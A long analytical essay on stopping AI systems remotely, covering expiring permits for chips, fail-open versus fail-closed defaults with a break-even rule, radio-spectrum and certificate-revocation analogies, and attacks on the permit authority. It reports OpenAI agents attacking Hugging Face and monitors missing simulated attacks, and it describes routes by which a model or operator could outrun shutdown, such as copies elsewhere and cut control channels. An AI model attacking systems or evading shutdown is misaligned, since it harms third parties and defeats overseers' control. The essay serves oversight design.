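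To stop the chips, somebody has to cut the power between the backup supply and the machines, or wait for the fuel to run out. The switch for this is inside the building, and the data centre's operator controls it. The sixth step of the ladder therefore often needs the operator's cooperation, and the fourth step failed because that cooperation was missing. Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue* (2026) describes the obstacle to a fast power cut as mainly legal, but even if the law let the utility act at once, the backup generators would still run.

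A sudden disconnection also disturbs the grid. PJM saw large swings in voltage and frequency on 22 July and needed nine minutes to bring supply and demand back within limits. A utility that disconnected a very large data centre on purpose could warn the grid operator first and reduce the load in stages. The model would still keep running if the backup generators started as designed.

### Copies that the switch doesn't reach

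Each of these switches works on a particular account, machine or building, so a model that also runs somewhere else needs another switch there. Running a model takes far less computing power than training it. Colgan and colleagues point out that the sites able to run an advanced model are therefore smaller, more numerous and harder to see than those able to produce one.

When a developer licenses its model to other operators, each operator controls its own copy. The contract could require every operator to run a permit check, which would give the developer a control channel to each site. That would help with operators that are careless or have lost control of their system. But an operator that wanted to keep the model running could remove the check, since it administers the servers.

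Anyone can download and run an openly released model, and the developer cannot take the weights back. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* notes that people can use and modify these models with little oversight, which makes incidents harder to detect. Someone who knows where a copy is running can still cut off its network or power. Withholding a chip license could also stop it, but only if the chips had required licenses from the start.

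Models on phones, vehicles and robots raise a different problem because they may lose contact during normal work. Suppose a survey robot regularly spends three weeks in a valley with no signal. A stop order could take up to three weeks to reach it. A one-day permit would stop the robot on the second day of every trip, while a three-week permit could let it run for up to three weeks after the authority wanted it to stop. A fallback level could help by letting the robot keep taking measurements after a day without contact, but not dig or enter new ground. A stop button on the robot would also work without a signal, if somebody was near enough to press it.

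Colgan and colleagues acknowledge that a shutdown will probably fail if an agent can set itself up on other computers faster than people can detect it and issue an order. Their analysis covers systems that can't do this quickly. For those, a power cut or a facility shutdown can still help, but only if someone finds the right building in time.

### Noticing, deciding and stopping

The delay before a remote limit takes effect includes the time needed to notice a problem, decide what to do and stop the system. Permit lengths and network speeds affect only the stopping time, which may be the shortest of the three.

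OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July 2026. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, reports that Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, that OpenAI began investigating related activity on its own systems on 19 July, and that OpenAI recognised on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that its agents were responsible.

A faster switch would have made almost no difference to that nine-day delay. A ten-minute permit can take 10 minutes and 36 seconds to stop a system, which is less than a thousandth of that time. The permit wouldn't have expired by itself either, because an authority that hasn't noticed a problem keeps renewing it. At one renewal every two minutes, the authority would have approved the system about 6,500 times between 11 and 20 July.

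OpenAI had also missed an earlier chance to act. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, two weeks before the attack, but on-call staff decided that the evaluation didn't need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*.

Axios reports that OpenAI has since begun requiring responders to pause apparently dangerous activity reported by its monitoring system unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. Doubt now leads to a pause, much as silence does in a design that fails closed. People still have to carry out the pause, although OpenAI says it wants fully autonomous shutdown for severe cases. The rule also wouldn't help if staff dismissed a real warning, as they did in June.

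OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. If so, 30 minutes for a decision and about 11 minutes for a permit to expire would have left plenty of time. But designing a monitor that would have caught a known incident is easier than designing one that will catch the next. Anthropic tested its own monitoring on 40 simulated attacks, with ten trials of each. The monitoring missed 20 of the attacks in all ten trials and caught only eight every time. Because the attacks were designed to test the system, the results don't give a detection rate for real incidents, but they show that an authority can't count on getting an alarm.

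Even when an alarm is clear, it may not be clear who should act. RAND found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response, and the industry's safety frameworks still differ on how to escalate one. An authority can settle some of this in advance by agreeing thresholds with the companies involved and keeping an up-to-date list of who holds each switch. It can also rehearse a shutdown and measure how long each part takes.

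Narrow switches can also help staff decide faster, because a mistaken stop interrupts less work and they have less reason to wait until they are certain. If a suspicious agent uses 100 of the model's 10,000 chips, pausing it for 30 minutes while staff investigate loses 50 chip-hours. Stopping the whole model for the same time loses 5,000, and disconnecting the building also interrupts every other tenant.

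## Stop, continue or slow down: choosing the default for accidental outages

When a connection fails by accident, such as when a digger cuts a cable, the failure is unrelated to what the AI system is doing, so the authority is no more likely to want a stop during the outage than at any other time. A designer can therefore estimate how often an outage will coincide with a need to stop, and compare the harm from letting the system continue with the loss from stopping it unnecessarily.

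### The break-even rule

Let p be the chance that the authority would have wanted a stop during the outage. Let H be the harm the system does in each hour that it runs when it should have stopped, and D the loss in each hour that it stands idle when it could have run. On average, running on costs pH an hour and stopping costs (1 − p)D. Stopping is the better default when

pH > (1 − p)D,

or, put another way, when p is greater than D / (D + H).

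If D is $1 million and H is $1 billion, the break-even value of p is 1 in 1,001, or about 0.1%. A designer who expects more than one outage in a thousand to coincide with a need to stop should make stopping the default. These amounts are illustrative, as are those in the table and in later calculations that put a price on harm.

| System | Loss per hour from a needless stop (D) | Harm per hour from running on (H) | Stop if p is above |
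|---|---|---|---|
| First example | $1 million | $1 billion | 0.1% |
| Customer-service chatbot | $100,000 | $1 million | 9% |
| Hospital tool that drafts treatment plans | $5 million | $20 million | 20% |
| Cyber-capable agent | $200,000 | $2 billion | 0.01% |

The hospital tool can do 20 times as much harm per hour as the chatbot, yet its break-even is higher because hospital staff lose so much when it stops. The break-even also depends on which harm the designer considers. If a faulty update could make the tool recommend dangerous doses in many hospitals at once, H might be $500 million an hour, and the break-even would fall from 20% to 1%.

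To estimate p, suppose the authority expects to need a stop once in ten years, and the danger lasts a day. The chance that a stop is needed at a random moment is then 1 in 3,650, or about 0.03%. According to the table, the cyber-capable agent should stop during an outage and the other three systems should keep running.

The estimates for the agent are also the least certain. If H were actually ten times lower and D ten times higher, the agent's break-even would be 1% instead of 0.01%, and it too should keep running.

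### How long to wait before stopping

A fixed p doesn't account for the permit's last renewal, which is known at the enforcement point. The authority renewed the permit shortly before the connection failed, so it presumably saw no reason for a stop then. The chance that a stop is needed therefore starts near zero and rises as the outage goes on.

If the authority expects to need a stop once in ten years (about 87,600 hours), the chance that the need has arisen since the last renewal is about 1 in 87,600 after one hour and 2 in 87,600 after two. It levels off at 0.03% after a day, because each danger lasts only a day. The chance reaches the cyber-capable agent's break-even of 0.01% after about nine hours, so the agent should keep running until then and stop. If the authority expects to need a stop once a year, the agent should stop after about 53 minutes.

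A renewal shows only that the authority had noticed nothing wrong, and serious problems can go unnoticed for days. OpenAI, for example, took nine days to recognise its agents' attack on Hugging Face. For dangers that people are slow to notice, a recent renewal is weak evidence of safety, so the grace period should be shorter.

The time it takes to restart a model is a reason to wait longer before stopping it. If a model takes two hours to return to full service, a ten-minute outage that triggers a stop leaves its users without full service for more than two hours.

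How much a grace period helps depends on how long outages last. Six large ones in 2025 ranged from under half an hour to most of a day:

- Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, had a fault on 5 December that lasted about 25 minutes.
- Starlink's satellite internet service failed for about two and a half hours on 24 July.
- Google Cloud's June outage took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes to clear.
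- A second Cloudflare fault, on 18 November, lasted nearly six hours.
- Microsoft's Azure Front Door, which routes traffic to online services, was faulty for more than eight hours on 29 October.
- Amazon's data centres in Northern Virginia needed about 15 hours to recover fully on 20 October.

The table shows how many of the six each grace period would have covered, and how much harm a system with an H of $1 billion could do in that time if it should have stopped at the start.

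| Grace period | Outages covered, out of six | Harm if a stop was needed from the start |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 0 | $167 million |
| 1 hour | 1 | $1 billion |
| 6 hours | 4 | $6 billion |
| 1 day | 6 | $24 billion |

These outage lengths run until full recovery, so they overstate how long a permit service would have been unreachable. Most of Cloudflare's traffic was flowing again about three hours into its November outage, and Amazon took about as long to fix the database fault that started its own. By that measure, a six-hour grace period would have covered five of the six outages.

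The list is also biased towards long outages, because short ones rarely make the news. A ten-minute grace period would not have covered any of these six outages, but it does cover much more common faults, such as a router restarting or a link dropping for a minute.

### Radios that go silent

The United States has for years used expiring permits in the 3.5 GHz radio band, where commercial broadband networks share frequencies with military radars, many of them on ships. An automated server called a spectrum access system is the authority, and each commercial base station is an enforcement point. A base station that keeps transmitting at the wrong moment could interfere with a radar.

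The federal rules in the eCFR combine stop orders with permits. A base station needs the server's authorization before it first transmits, and it has 60 seconds to obey an instruction to stop, change frequency or change power. Phones and other devices that connect to the station have 10 seconds to obey an instruction. They may operate only while they can receive and decode the station's authorization signal, so they must stop transmitting if the station does.

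The stations also have to renew their permission. NTIA's *Promoting Investment in the 3550-3700 MHz Band*, a letter from the agency that manages the federal government's use of radio frequencies, describes servers reauthorizing every station at least once every five minutes. According to Nokia's *CBSD heartbeat parameters*, a manual for one such station, if the server doesn't answer before a timer runs out, the station stops transmitting within the next 60 seconds. Google, which runs one of the servers, used to set the timer to four minutes, so the timer and the 60 seconds together came to the five-minute limit.

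This protected the radars, but it also meant that a commercial network far from any radar would go off the air after a few minutes without internet. In September 2023 NTIA (2023) notified the regulator, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), that servers could extend the five minutes to 24 hours for some stations. RCR Wireless sets out which ones:

| Where the station is | Frequencies | Longest time without reauthorization |
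|---|---|---|
| Outside the areas around protected radars | 3.55–3.7 GHz | 24 hours |
| Inside those areas | 3.65–3.7 GHz | 24 hours |
| Inside those areas | 3.55–3.65 GHz | 5 minutes |

Two identical radios can therefore have grace periods that differ by a factor of 288. This fits the break-even rule, since D is about the same for both but H is close to zero where there is no radar to disturb. Google was more cautious than required and extended its timer to six hours, only for customers who opted in.

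An authority could set permits for AI systems in the same way. A model could have a day's grace if it only answers questions, but five minutes if it has access to other companies' networks. The permit service would need a record of which tools each copy has, much as the spectrum server needs each radio's location. FCC rules require stations to report their horizontal position to within 50 metres, and stations not installed by a professional must report within 60 seconds if they move more than 50 metres.

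A longer timer applies to all unknown outages over a period of years, but the FCC has also granted exceptions for particular outages. The FCC's *Promoting Investment in the 3550–3700 MHz Band* (2024) describes a waiver for the National Football League, whose coaches talk to each other over radios in this band. If a stadium loses its internet connection during a game, the coaches can keep using radios that a server had already authorized. In return, the league must have more than one internet provider and submit detailed reports. In the same document, the FCC asked whether it should give all operators time-limited relief when a server fails.

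Storms led to a bolder exception. Coastal sensors detect the radars and alert the servers when one is active. The system fails closed: if a sensor can't determine whether a radar is active, the system has to assume one is and clear the frequencies. In August 2023 Hurricane Idalia was about to cut power in Florida, and Google expected the outages to outlast the 24 to 48 hours of battery power in most of its sensors. Its servers would then have stopped hundreds of base stations from transmitting, and as many as tens of thousands of customers could have lost service while trying to follow news of the storm.

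The FCC let Google treat the radars as inactive, but only where sensors had lost power or their data connection (*Google LLC Expedited Request for Emergency Waiver of Citizens Broadband Radio Service*, 2023). The affected areas therefore failed open while the waiver lasted. It expired after two weeks, or sooner if both power and data were restored. Google also had to restore protection immediately if the FCC, NTIA or the Defense Department told it to.

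The FCC could do this because it learned of the hurricane independently of the sensors, so it knew the probable cause of their silence before it began. An authority for AI systems could likewise lengthen permits for data centres in a storm's path, provided it acts before the connection fails. The FCC had issued similar waivers for at least four earlier storms, and it granted another in July 2026, when Bertha threatened (FCC, 2026). A regulator that repeatedly waives a default for storms might do better to write the exception into the rules.

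The rules also set a much longer timer. Some commercial users pay for priority, and the server protects the area around their stations from interference. If one of those stations makes no contact for seven days, the server stops counting it as in use and no longer protects its area. The station's permission to transmit lapses long before that, so the server never gives away frequencies that a silent station could still be using. A ledger for AI capacity likewise needs to let a silent site's permission expire before it gives that site's capacity to another.

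### Cranes, solar panels and drones

A radio can go silent without hurting anyone except its users, and a crane driven by wireless handset is similar, as long as it holds its load when it stops. The European Union's Machinery Directive requires a machine with wireless controls to stop automatically when it no longer receives correct control signals, including when communication is lost. A remote-controlled vehicle must also stop if no validation signal arrives within a specified time, although the directive doesn't set that time. Both requirements work as dead-man's switches, so a flat battery in the handset stops the machine.

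Many newer rooftop solar systems in South Australia drop to a fallback level when they lose their internet connection. The network company can vary how much power these systems send to the grid, usually between 1.5 and 10 kilowatts, and a disconnected system may still export 1.5 kilowatts. Too much solar power at midday can overload the local grid, but the grid can absorb a little from every roof, and households can keep using their own solar electricity. Because the harm depends on total exports, the company can set the fallback at a level the grid can handle from all the disconnected systems together.

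A drone can't stop in mid-flight, because it would fall. European rules for several classes of drone require a reliable and predictable way either to recover a lost link or to end the flight in a way that reduces the danger to people in the air and on the ground. When they lose the link, many drones fly back to where they took off, or land.

AI systems fall into all of these groups. A model that answers questions can stop between answers, as a crane stops between movements. A cap on total computing power resembles the solar limit. An agent halfway through moving a hospital's records to a new database is more like the drone, because stopping at once could leave the records split between two systems. It needs a short, fixed procedure for finishing or undoing the move, which the designer should write before the agent starts work.

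### San Francisco, December 2025

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to almost a third of San Francisco. Waymo's driverless cars had a procedure for dark traffic lights, but part of it relied on remote help, which fell behind during the blackout (see the first section).

The fullest account of the consequences is SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), a filing to the state regulator on behalf of the city's transport, police, fire and emergency departments. It cites Waymo figures showing that 829 of the company's cars were in the outage area between noon and 11 p.m., and that they stopped for more than two minutes 1,593 times. In 96% of those stops, the car eventually drove on. The city assumes that up to 64 of the others needed somebody to come and move the car.

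One ambulance set out at 5:14 p.m., encountered a disabled Waymo car on the way, and arrived 40 minutes late. Another car blocked a fire crew heading to a burning building, and a dispatcher who called Waymo was still on hold ten minutes later. Firefighters had to move a third car at the substation before more crews could get in. A public transport vehicle was stuck behind a stopped car for 41 minutes.

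The stopped cars also took up the time of emergency staff, who were already overloaded with about 40% more calls than on an average day. Between roughly 3 and 8 p.m., dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on those calls. One call lasted 53 minutes, most of it on hold.

SFMTA counted 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. It believes staff left many others unreported because they had more urgent work, but cautions that the city's records can't fully separate the effect of the cars from that of the power cut.

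Waymo's Chinmay Jain told the city's supervisors in March 2026 that the cars had few problems early in the blackout, according to The Voice of San Francisco. By evening they were meeting more dark junctions and asking for more checks than staff could handle. Any remote service falls behind when requests arrive faster than it can answer them. For example, if staff can answer 20 requests a minute and the cars make 30, then after half an hour 300 requests are waiting, and a car that asks at that point will wait 15 minutes.

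A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society notes that some robotaxis also blocked others, so staff might have had to free particular cars first. That is difficult if the remote service handles each car as a separate case.

The trouble continued after Waymo suspended rides at 5:55 p.m., and the largest number of reports came between 6 and 8 p.m. Suspending rides doesn't clear a junction, and each car still had to find somewhere to park.

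KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that the supervisors doubted that Waymo's promised changes were enough. Waymo apologised at the hearing. According to the county's transport authority, SFCTA, the company also agreed with officials that the city relies too much on first responders to move disabled cars.

Waymo says it introduced the confirmation checks out of caution when it had fewer cars, and that they worked in smaller outages. Its remedy is to send the cars information about regional power cuts, so that they cross junctions more decisively when the traffic lights are out. In effect, the company moved its default from waiting towards continuing after seeing the problems that waiting caused.

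The case shows that D can grow faster than the number of AI systems that stop. One stopped car delays a few drivers, but several hundred can delay an ambulance. A company that measures D by switching off one customer's agent for an hour will underestimate the loss when every customer's agent stops at once. A default that includes asking a person for help also requires enough people to respond when every system asks at the same time.

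### The case for stopping

A system that stops can do only limited harm, and the authority knows when that harm will end. This matters most when nobody can estimate H. After a needless stop, a company can count the hours it lost and compensate its customers. If an agent has spent those hours breaking into hospital networks, the harm may be much larger than anyone assumed, and the company can't undo it.

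Stopping also gives the operator a reason to keep the control channel working. A company that loses money whenever its permits lapse will pay for a second cable and a satellite link. If its system kept running, it would have little reason to repair the channel quickly, or even to notice that it was down. The FCC had to make a second internet provider a condition of the football waiver because the waiver removed the league's incentive to have one.

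If a system doesn't stop automatically, a person has to be able to stop it on the spot, and many organisations aren't ready to do that. ITPro cites a Kiteworks survey of 459 security and compliance professionals, which found that 79% of organisations had no tested way to shut down an active AI agent in real time. Kiteworks sells security products, so it benefits from alarming results. But even if the true figure were half as high, many agents would have no reliable limit during an outage except the one their designers built in.

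### The case for continuing

Most outages have harmless causes, so a system that fails closed will usually stop when it didn't need to. These stops harm people who had no part in choosing the default. Darren Guccione of the company Keeper Security told ITPro that smaller firms are more likely to depend on the same few frontier models, which puts them at greater risk when one of those models becomes unavailable. They can prepare fallback plans, and another security executive in the article advises them to line up alternative models. But an alternative won't help much if it gets its permits over the same failed network.

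Accidental outages also tend to happen when people most need information and emergency services, because hurricanes and blackouts break connections. An average D measured over a normal year is therefore too low for the hours when the default applies. In the hospital example, doubling D to $10 million during a disaster raises the break-even from 20% to 33%.

Stopping also makes restarting harder, because the stopped systems all request new permits at once when the permit service returns. *A Study of Timing Constraints and SAS Overload of SAS-CBSD Protocol* examined a similar problem in the 3.5 GHz band, where heartbeats and permission requests fail as more radios share one server. It used servers that handle 40 or 60 requests a second. At 40 a second, a server needs a little over four minutes to answer 10,000 radios that reconnect together, and about 42 minutes for 100,000. Radios that time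 out and retry make the queue longer.

Systems that are still running when the service returns cause less of a rush, because those with plenty of time left on their permits can wait. If the systems have already stopped, the authority can bring them back in groups, as Waymo did when it returned its cars to their depots in waves. Random delays before each request have a similar effect. Both methods protect the server but keep some users waiting longer.

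These arguments are strong for a chatbot or a hospital tool and much weaker for a system that could do great harm within an hour. They also depend on the outage really being an accident.

### Reduced capacity or fewer permitted actions

A fallback level of reduced capacity is worthwhile only if it removes a larger share of the harm than of the useful work. If harm and useful work both rise in proportion to capacity, the expected loss at half capacity is exactly midway between the loss from running at full capacity and the loss from stopping. Whichever of those two options has the smaller expected loss is then also better than running at half capacity.

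A fallback level can often keep a larger share of the value than of the harm, because an operator can serve the most important users first. In the example with a D of $1 million and an H of $1 billion, suppose a fifth of the capacity keeps 70% of the value and 20% of the harm. At a p of 0.1%, running and stopping each cost about $1 million an hour on average. The fallback level costs about $500,000, of which about $300,000 is work that users lose and the rest is expected harm. It is the best of the three defaults when p is between about 0.04% and 0.35%. The system should run normally below that range and stop above it.

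The same cut does little to contain the cyber-capable agent. Restricting the agent's actions is more promising. During an outage, the enforcement point could let the agent read files and draft reports but block it from running code on other machines, using passwords or sending anything outside the company. The table compares the options at a p of 0.1%, again with illustrative figures.

| Default for the cyber-capable agent | Harm that remains | Value that remains | Average cost per hour |
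|---|---|---|---|
| Keep running | 100% | 100% | $2 million |
| A fifth of capacity | 90% | 70% | $1.86 million |
| Restricted actions | 1% | 50% | $120,000 |
| Stop | 0% | 0% | $200,000 |

With these figures, restricting actions is the best option only if it prevents at least 95% of the harm. If it left 10% of the harm instead of 1%, it would cost about $300,000 an hour, more than stopping would. A designer who can't show that the restriction meets the 95% threshold should let the agent stop.

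The enforcement point also has to apply the restriction without outside help, because querying a remote server or referring doubtful cases to staff would need the connection that has failed. The list of permitted actions therefore has to be short and simple enough to check locally. For the hospital tool, the list might let staff see existing treatment plans and allergy warnings but not request new doses.

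The chance that a stop is needed grows during an outage, so a designer can combine a grace period, a restriction and a stop, in that order. Suppose the authority expects to need a stop once a year, and the restriction leaves 10% of the harm and half the value. Under the break-even rule, the cyber-capable agent should work normally for about half an hour after losing contact, then switch to restricted actions, and stop about four and a half hours into the outage. If the restriction left 1% of the harm, the agent would switch at about the same time but could continue with restricted actions until somebody repaired the connection.

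## People who cut the connection or attack the authority

What a person gains by deliberately cutting the connection depends on the system's default. If the system fails open, an operator who wants to escape a limit can cut the control channel and keep running. If it fails closed, a rival or an extortionist can cut the channel to take the service down.

An operator can cut the connection more easily than an outsider, because the cable runs into a building that the operator controls. An outsider has to reach the cable or flood the authority's server with traffic. Shorter permits reduce how long an operator can keep running after unplugging the cable, but they also make it easier for an outsider to shut chips down. With three-day licenses renewed every 12 hours, the operator gains at most about three days of running time, and an outsider has to block renewals for two and a half days before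 the first chip stops. With ten-minute permits renewed every two minutes, the operator gains only about ten minutes, but an outsider can stop the first chip by blocking renewals for eight minutes.

### What silence reveals

Suppose the operator of a fail-open system wants to evade the limit on 1 day in 10,000 and cuts the channel on 90% of those days. Suppose also that accidents break the channel on 1% of days. In a million days, the operator wants to evade the limit on 100 and cuts the channel on 90 of them, while accidents break it on about 10,000. If the channel is down today, the chance that the operator is evading the limit is therefore 90 in about 10,090, or 0.9%. That is about ninety times the 1 in 10,000 chance that the operator wants to evade it on any given day.

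This is an application of Bayes' rule, which updates the probability of a cause after somebody observes a possible effect. With E for evasion and S for silence, the rule is

P(E | S) = P(S | E) × P(E) / P(S).

Here P(S | E) is 0.9, P(E) is 0.0001 and P(S), the chance of silence from any cause, is about 0.0101.

An authority that accused every silent operator of cheating would be wrong more than 99 times in 100, but a 0.9% chance of cheating is enough to change some defaults. Under the break-even rule, the system in the previous section's first example should stop if the chance that a stop is needed exceeds 0.1%. It should keep running through an ordinary outage, but stop if its operator could plausibly have cut the connection deliberately. The customer-service chatbot, with a break-even of 9%, should keep running in both cases.

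A more reliable connection makes silence more suspicious. If a second cable cuts accidental outages to one day in 10,000, a million days contain about 100 accidental silences and still 90 deliberate ones, assuming the operator can unplug both cables. The chance of evasion given silence is then 47%. A longer outage is also more suspicious, because somebody usually repairs an accidental fault, while an operator who is evading a limit doesn't want to reconnect. With only one cable, if one accident in 20 lasts more than a day and every deliberate cut does, the chance of evasion rises from 0.9% to about 15% after a day.

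The 90% figure depends on the default. An operator gains nothing by cutting the channel if the system fails closed, so few would do it. If would-be evaders lost contact at the same rate as everyone else, 1% on a given day, lost contact would not be evidence of evasion. A cut would then be more likely to come from somebody who wanted the system to stop, and that person would choose a time when stopping it would do the most harm.

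### How web browsers handled failed checks

This choice of default has had a longer and far larger test on the web than in any AI system. When a browser connects to a secure site, the site presents a certificate, which is a statement signed by a certificate authority that a particular cryptographic key belongs to a particular organisation, such as a bank. A thief who steals the bank's private key can impersonate the bank until the certificate expires, so the authority can revoke the certificate early. The certificate works like a permit and the revocation like a stop order, which the browser has to collect by checking with the authority that the certificate is still valid. The usual way to check a single certificate is the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP).

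Browsers accepted a certificate if the check got no answer. Engineers call this soft-fail, and it is the same as failing open. Browser makers had two reasons not to require an answer. Hotel Wi-Fi networks, for example, often block all outside traffic until a guest logs in, and the login page may itself need a certificate check, so the guest would be locked out. Requiring an answer would also mean that an authority's breakdown took down large parts of the web.

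*Revocation doesn't work* (2011), a post on the blog ImperialViolet by Adam Langley, who worked on Google's Chrome browser, describes a test of this default. Langley built a program that sat between a browser and the internet, letting secure connections through but answering every revocation check with an error. Internet Explorer 8 showed no sign of a problem. Firefox 3.6 removed its usual mark for higher-security certificates, a change Langley didn't notice at first. Chrome 12 displayed a small warning that it also used for a less serious fault, and Langley suspected many people would ignore it.

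Anyone running a fake Wi-Fi hotspot, or a government that controlled the cables into a country, could also block the check. Those with the most reason to use a revoked certificate were often the best placed to do this. In ImperialViolet's *Revocation checking and Chrome's CRL* (2012), Langley compared soft-fail checking to a seat belt that snaps in a crash, because it works 99% of the time but only when nobody needs it.

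An attacker close to the bank's server rather than the user couldn't block the check so easily. But authorities' answers typically stayed valid for days, so this attacker could save a favourable answer from before the revocation and present it afterward. According to ImperialViolet's *No, don't enable revocation checking* (2014), an attacker who controlled the site could also get new certificates from other authorities, because those authorities checked ownership by sending an email or looking for a special page on the site.

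Failing closed would have stopped the attacker with the hotspot. The software firm GRC's *Why hasn't revocation been fixed?* argues that browsers should have failed closed, and reports that GRC's staff ran Firefox with its strict option on and never had a problem. Langley's 2014 post warned that strict checking would make each authority's OCSP server a target, because knocking out one server would take down every site that depended on it. GRC's experience doesn't show how the web would have behaved with the option on for everyone, because nobody had a reason to attack the servers just to hurt the few people who used it.

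For Chrome, Google instead compiled a daily list of the most important revocations and sent it to browsers with software updates. An attacker had to block an online check only during the attack, but to keep the list from a browser, the attacker had to block every update from the moment of revocation. That was hard for somebody running a fake hotspot in a café, but a data centre's owner who wanted to keep an AI model running could easily do it by leaving the network cable unplugged for months. The list was also too small for a mass revocation like the one that followed the Heartbleed security flaw in April 2014.

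### From revocation to expiry

Langley had already suggested a simpler remedy in 2011, which was to issue certificates that last only a few days. To revoke one, an authority would "just stop renewing it". A six-hour breakdown would no longer matter, because sites would still hold valid certificates. This is the same mechanism as the dead-man's switch in the AI chip proposals. Short-lived certificates took about 15 years to become generally available on the web.

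In July 2023 the CA/Browser Forum, where certificate authorities and browser makers agree on common rules, passed *Ballot SC063v4* (2023). The ballot made OCSP optional and defined short-lived certificates, which authorities need not revoke because they expire so soon. These certificates could last at most ten days at first, and at most seven if issued on or after 15 March 2026. Certificate authorities voted 28 to 1 in favor, and browser makers 3 to 0.

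In April 2025 the members also voted to shorten the maximum life of ordinary certificates, which was then 398 days. According to Helme, a security writer, the maximum fell to 200 days on 15 March 2026 and will fall to 100 days a year later and 47 days on 15 March 2029. Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla all voted in favour. No authority voted against the change, and five abstained.

CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) describes services that report revocations as unreliable but calls expiry dates "incredibly reliable". The rules require certificate authorities to revoke some faulty certificates within 24 hours, but the ballot notes that revocation doesn't consistently happen as expected, even when everyone knows which certificates are affected. An expiry date therefore protects users when an authority is slow to revoke a certificate, as well as when someone blocks the revocation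 check.

On 6 August 2025, the non-profit certificate authority Let's Encrypt shut down OCSP, its online service for checking whether a certificate had been revoked. *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life* (Aas, 2025) gives privacy as the main reason. Each check told the authority which site a person at a given internet address was visiting, and a court or government could have forced the authority to record it. The service had also become expensive to run, with about 340 billion requests a month at its peak. Let's Encrypt still publishes lists of revoked certificates. Google's certificate authority planned a similar change but postponed it to 1 May 2026 after customers asked for more time, according to Google Trust Services' *October 2025* (2025).

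A permit service for AI chips would raise the same privacy concern, because its records would show when each owner's chips were running and roughly how much work they did.

Since January 2026, anyone has been able to get a certificate from Let's Encrypt that lasts 160 hours, just under seven days. McPherrin (2026), in *6-day and IP Address Certificates are Generally Available*, explains that revocation often fails, so if the key for a 90-day certificate leaks, the site's users can be exposed for up to 90 days. The short certificates are optional, and Let's Encrypt doesn't plan to make them the default. *Certificate Lifetime Rationale and Plans*, updated in July 2026, states that the vast majority of Let's Encrypt certificates still last 90 days, and that Let's Encrypt will reduce the maximum to 45 days by February 2028.

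The change was slow because a six-day certificate needs software that renews it automatically, while a site can renew a 90-day one by hand if it has to. Owners of AI chips would need such software from the first day, since the permits proposed for the chips last between ten minutes and about a week.

Failing open looks even worse for AI limits than for browsers. A browser's user normally wants the check to work, and the attacker is someone else. In a data centre, the person who would block the check may own both the network and the machine that performs it.

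### Flooding the permit service

A system that fails closed gives attackers a reason to launch a denial-of-service attack, flooding the permit service with traffic until genuine requests can't get through. Petrie recommends multi-day licenses, which would force an attacker to keep up the attack for days.

Another possible defence is to have relay servers store answers and reuse them. At its peak, Let's Encrypt's OCSP service received more than 140,000 requests a second. Akamai donated a network of relay servers that handled this traffic and passed only about 15,000 requests a second to Let's Encrypt's own servers. AI permits can't fully use this defence, which works because many people ask about the same certificate and can receive the same stored answer.

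A permit that answers a nonce is different for every request, so relays can't store it in advance and the authority has to sign each one on request. An attacker can send the authority any number of invented nonces. The server can discard requests from unknown senders, but it still has to receive and inspect them. The numbered licenses in Petrie's 2024 design avoid this weakness because the authority can sign next month's licenses today and leave copies on dozens of servers, or with the chip's owner. An attacker would then have to block every copy, but an owner given licenses in advance would have a stockpile.

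### Stolen keys and destroyed keys

An attacker who steals the authority's private signing key can issue unlimited permits, and no chip can tell them from real ones. Destroying every copy of the key can stop every chip that depends on it, once the chip's remaining permission runs out. Whether the authority can recover depends on where the chip keeps the matching public key.

In Petrie's 2025 design, the manufacturer builds the public key into the circuit, so nobody can change it, including the authority. A stolen private key would therefore unlock those chips for the rest of their working lives, and a destroyed one would disable them permanently. In the 2024 design the public key is in the firmware, so the manufacturer could send out an update with a new one. Honest owners would presumably install the update after a key was destroyed, to get their chips working again, but after a theft, an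 owner with forged licenses would refuse it.

Replaceable keys also make the manufacturer's own signing key more valuable to attackers. Petrie points out that anyone who stole it could make altered firmware look legitimate, and that an employee could achieve the same result by introducing a back door. The regulator could therefore lose control of the chips even if its own key stayed secure.

Petrie's 2025 paper lists defences against both attacks, and each has a cost.

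The authority keeps several encrypted copies of the key in different places. Suppose each copy independently has a 1% chance of being destroyed in a year and a 0.1% chance of being stolen. Keeping three copies instead of one reduces the chance of losing the key from 1% to one in a million, but raises the chance of a theft from 0.1% to about 0.3%. Encrypting the copies helps protect against theft, but the authority must then also keep the means of decrypting them, and losing that is as bad as losing all the copies.

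**Secure key stores.** A hardware security module is a hardened device that signs messages without revealing the key. An intruder who takes over the authority's computers can't copy the key out of the module, but may still be able to make it sign messages. Each module can sign only a limited number of permits per second, and if one breaks, its replacement must already hold the key. Guards and locked rooms slow down thieves, but they also delay an engineer who has to reach the module while permits are running out.

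If a million chips were split into 20 equal batches, each with its own key, a thief with one key could unlock 50,000 chips. Petrie's design aims to prevent unauthorised use of 10,000 chips or more, so it would need at least 100 keys to keep batches down to that size. The authority is more likely to lose one of 100 keys than to lose the only key, but losing one of 100 stops only one batch. Using separate keys adds little protection if all 100 are kept in the same building.

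A permit can require **several signers**. Independent parties each hold a key, and the permit is valid only if enough of them sign it. This is the most useful of the four defenses because it protects against a dishonest signer as well as someone who steals a key.

### Three signatures out of five

Suppose five regulators each hold a key and a permit needs any three signatures. An attacker has to capture three signers to permit everything, or disable three to stop everything, because the remaining two can't issue a permit. In general, if a permit needs m of n signatures, an attacker has to capture m signers to permit everything or disable n − m + 1 to stop everything.

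The table compares five rules. The last column assumes that each signer is unreachable 1% of the time, independently of the others.

| Signatures needed | Signers to capture to permit everything | Signers to disable to stop everything | Time with too few signers reachable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 1 | 1 | 1% |
| 1 of 5 | 1 | 5 | 1 part in 10 billion |
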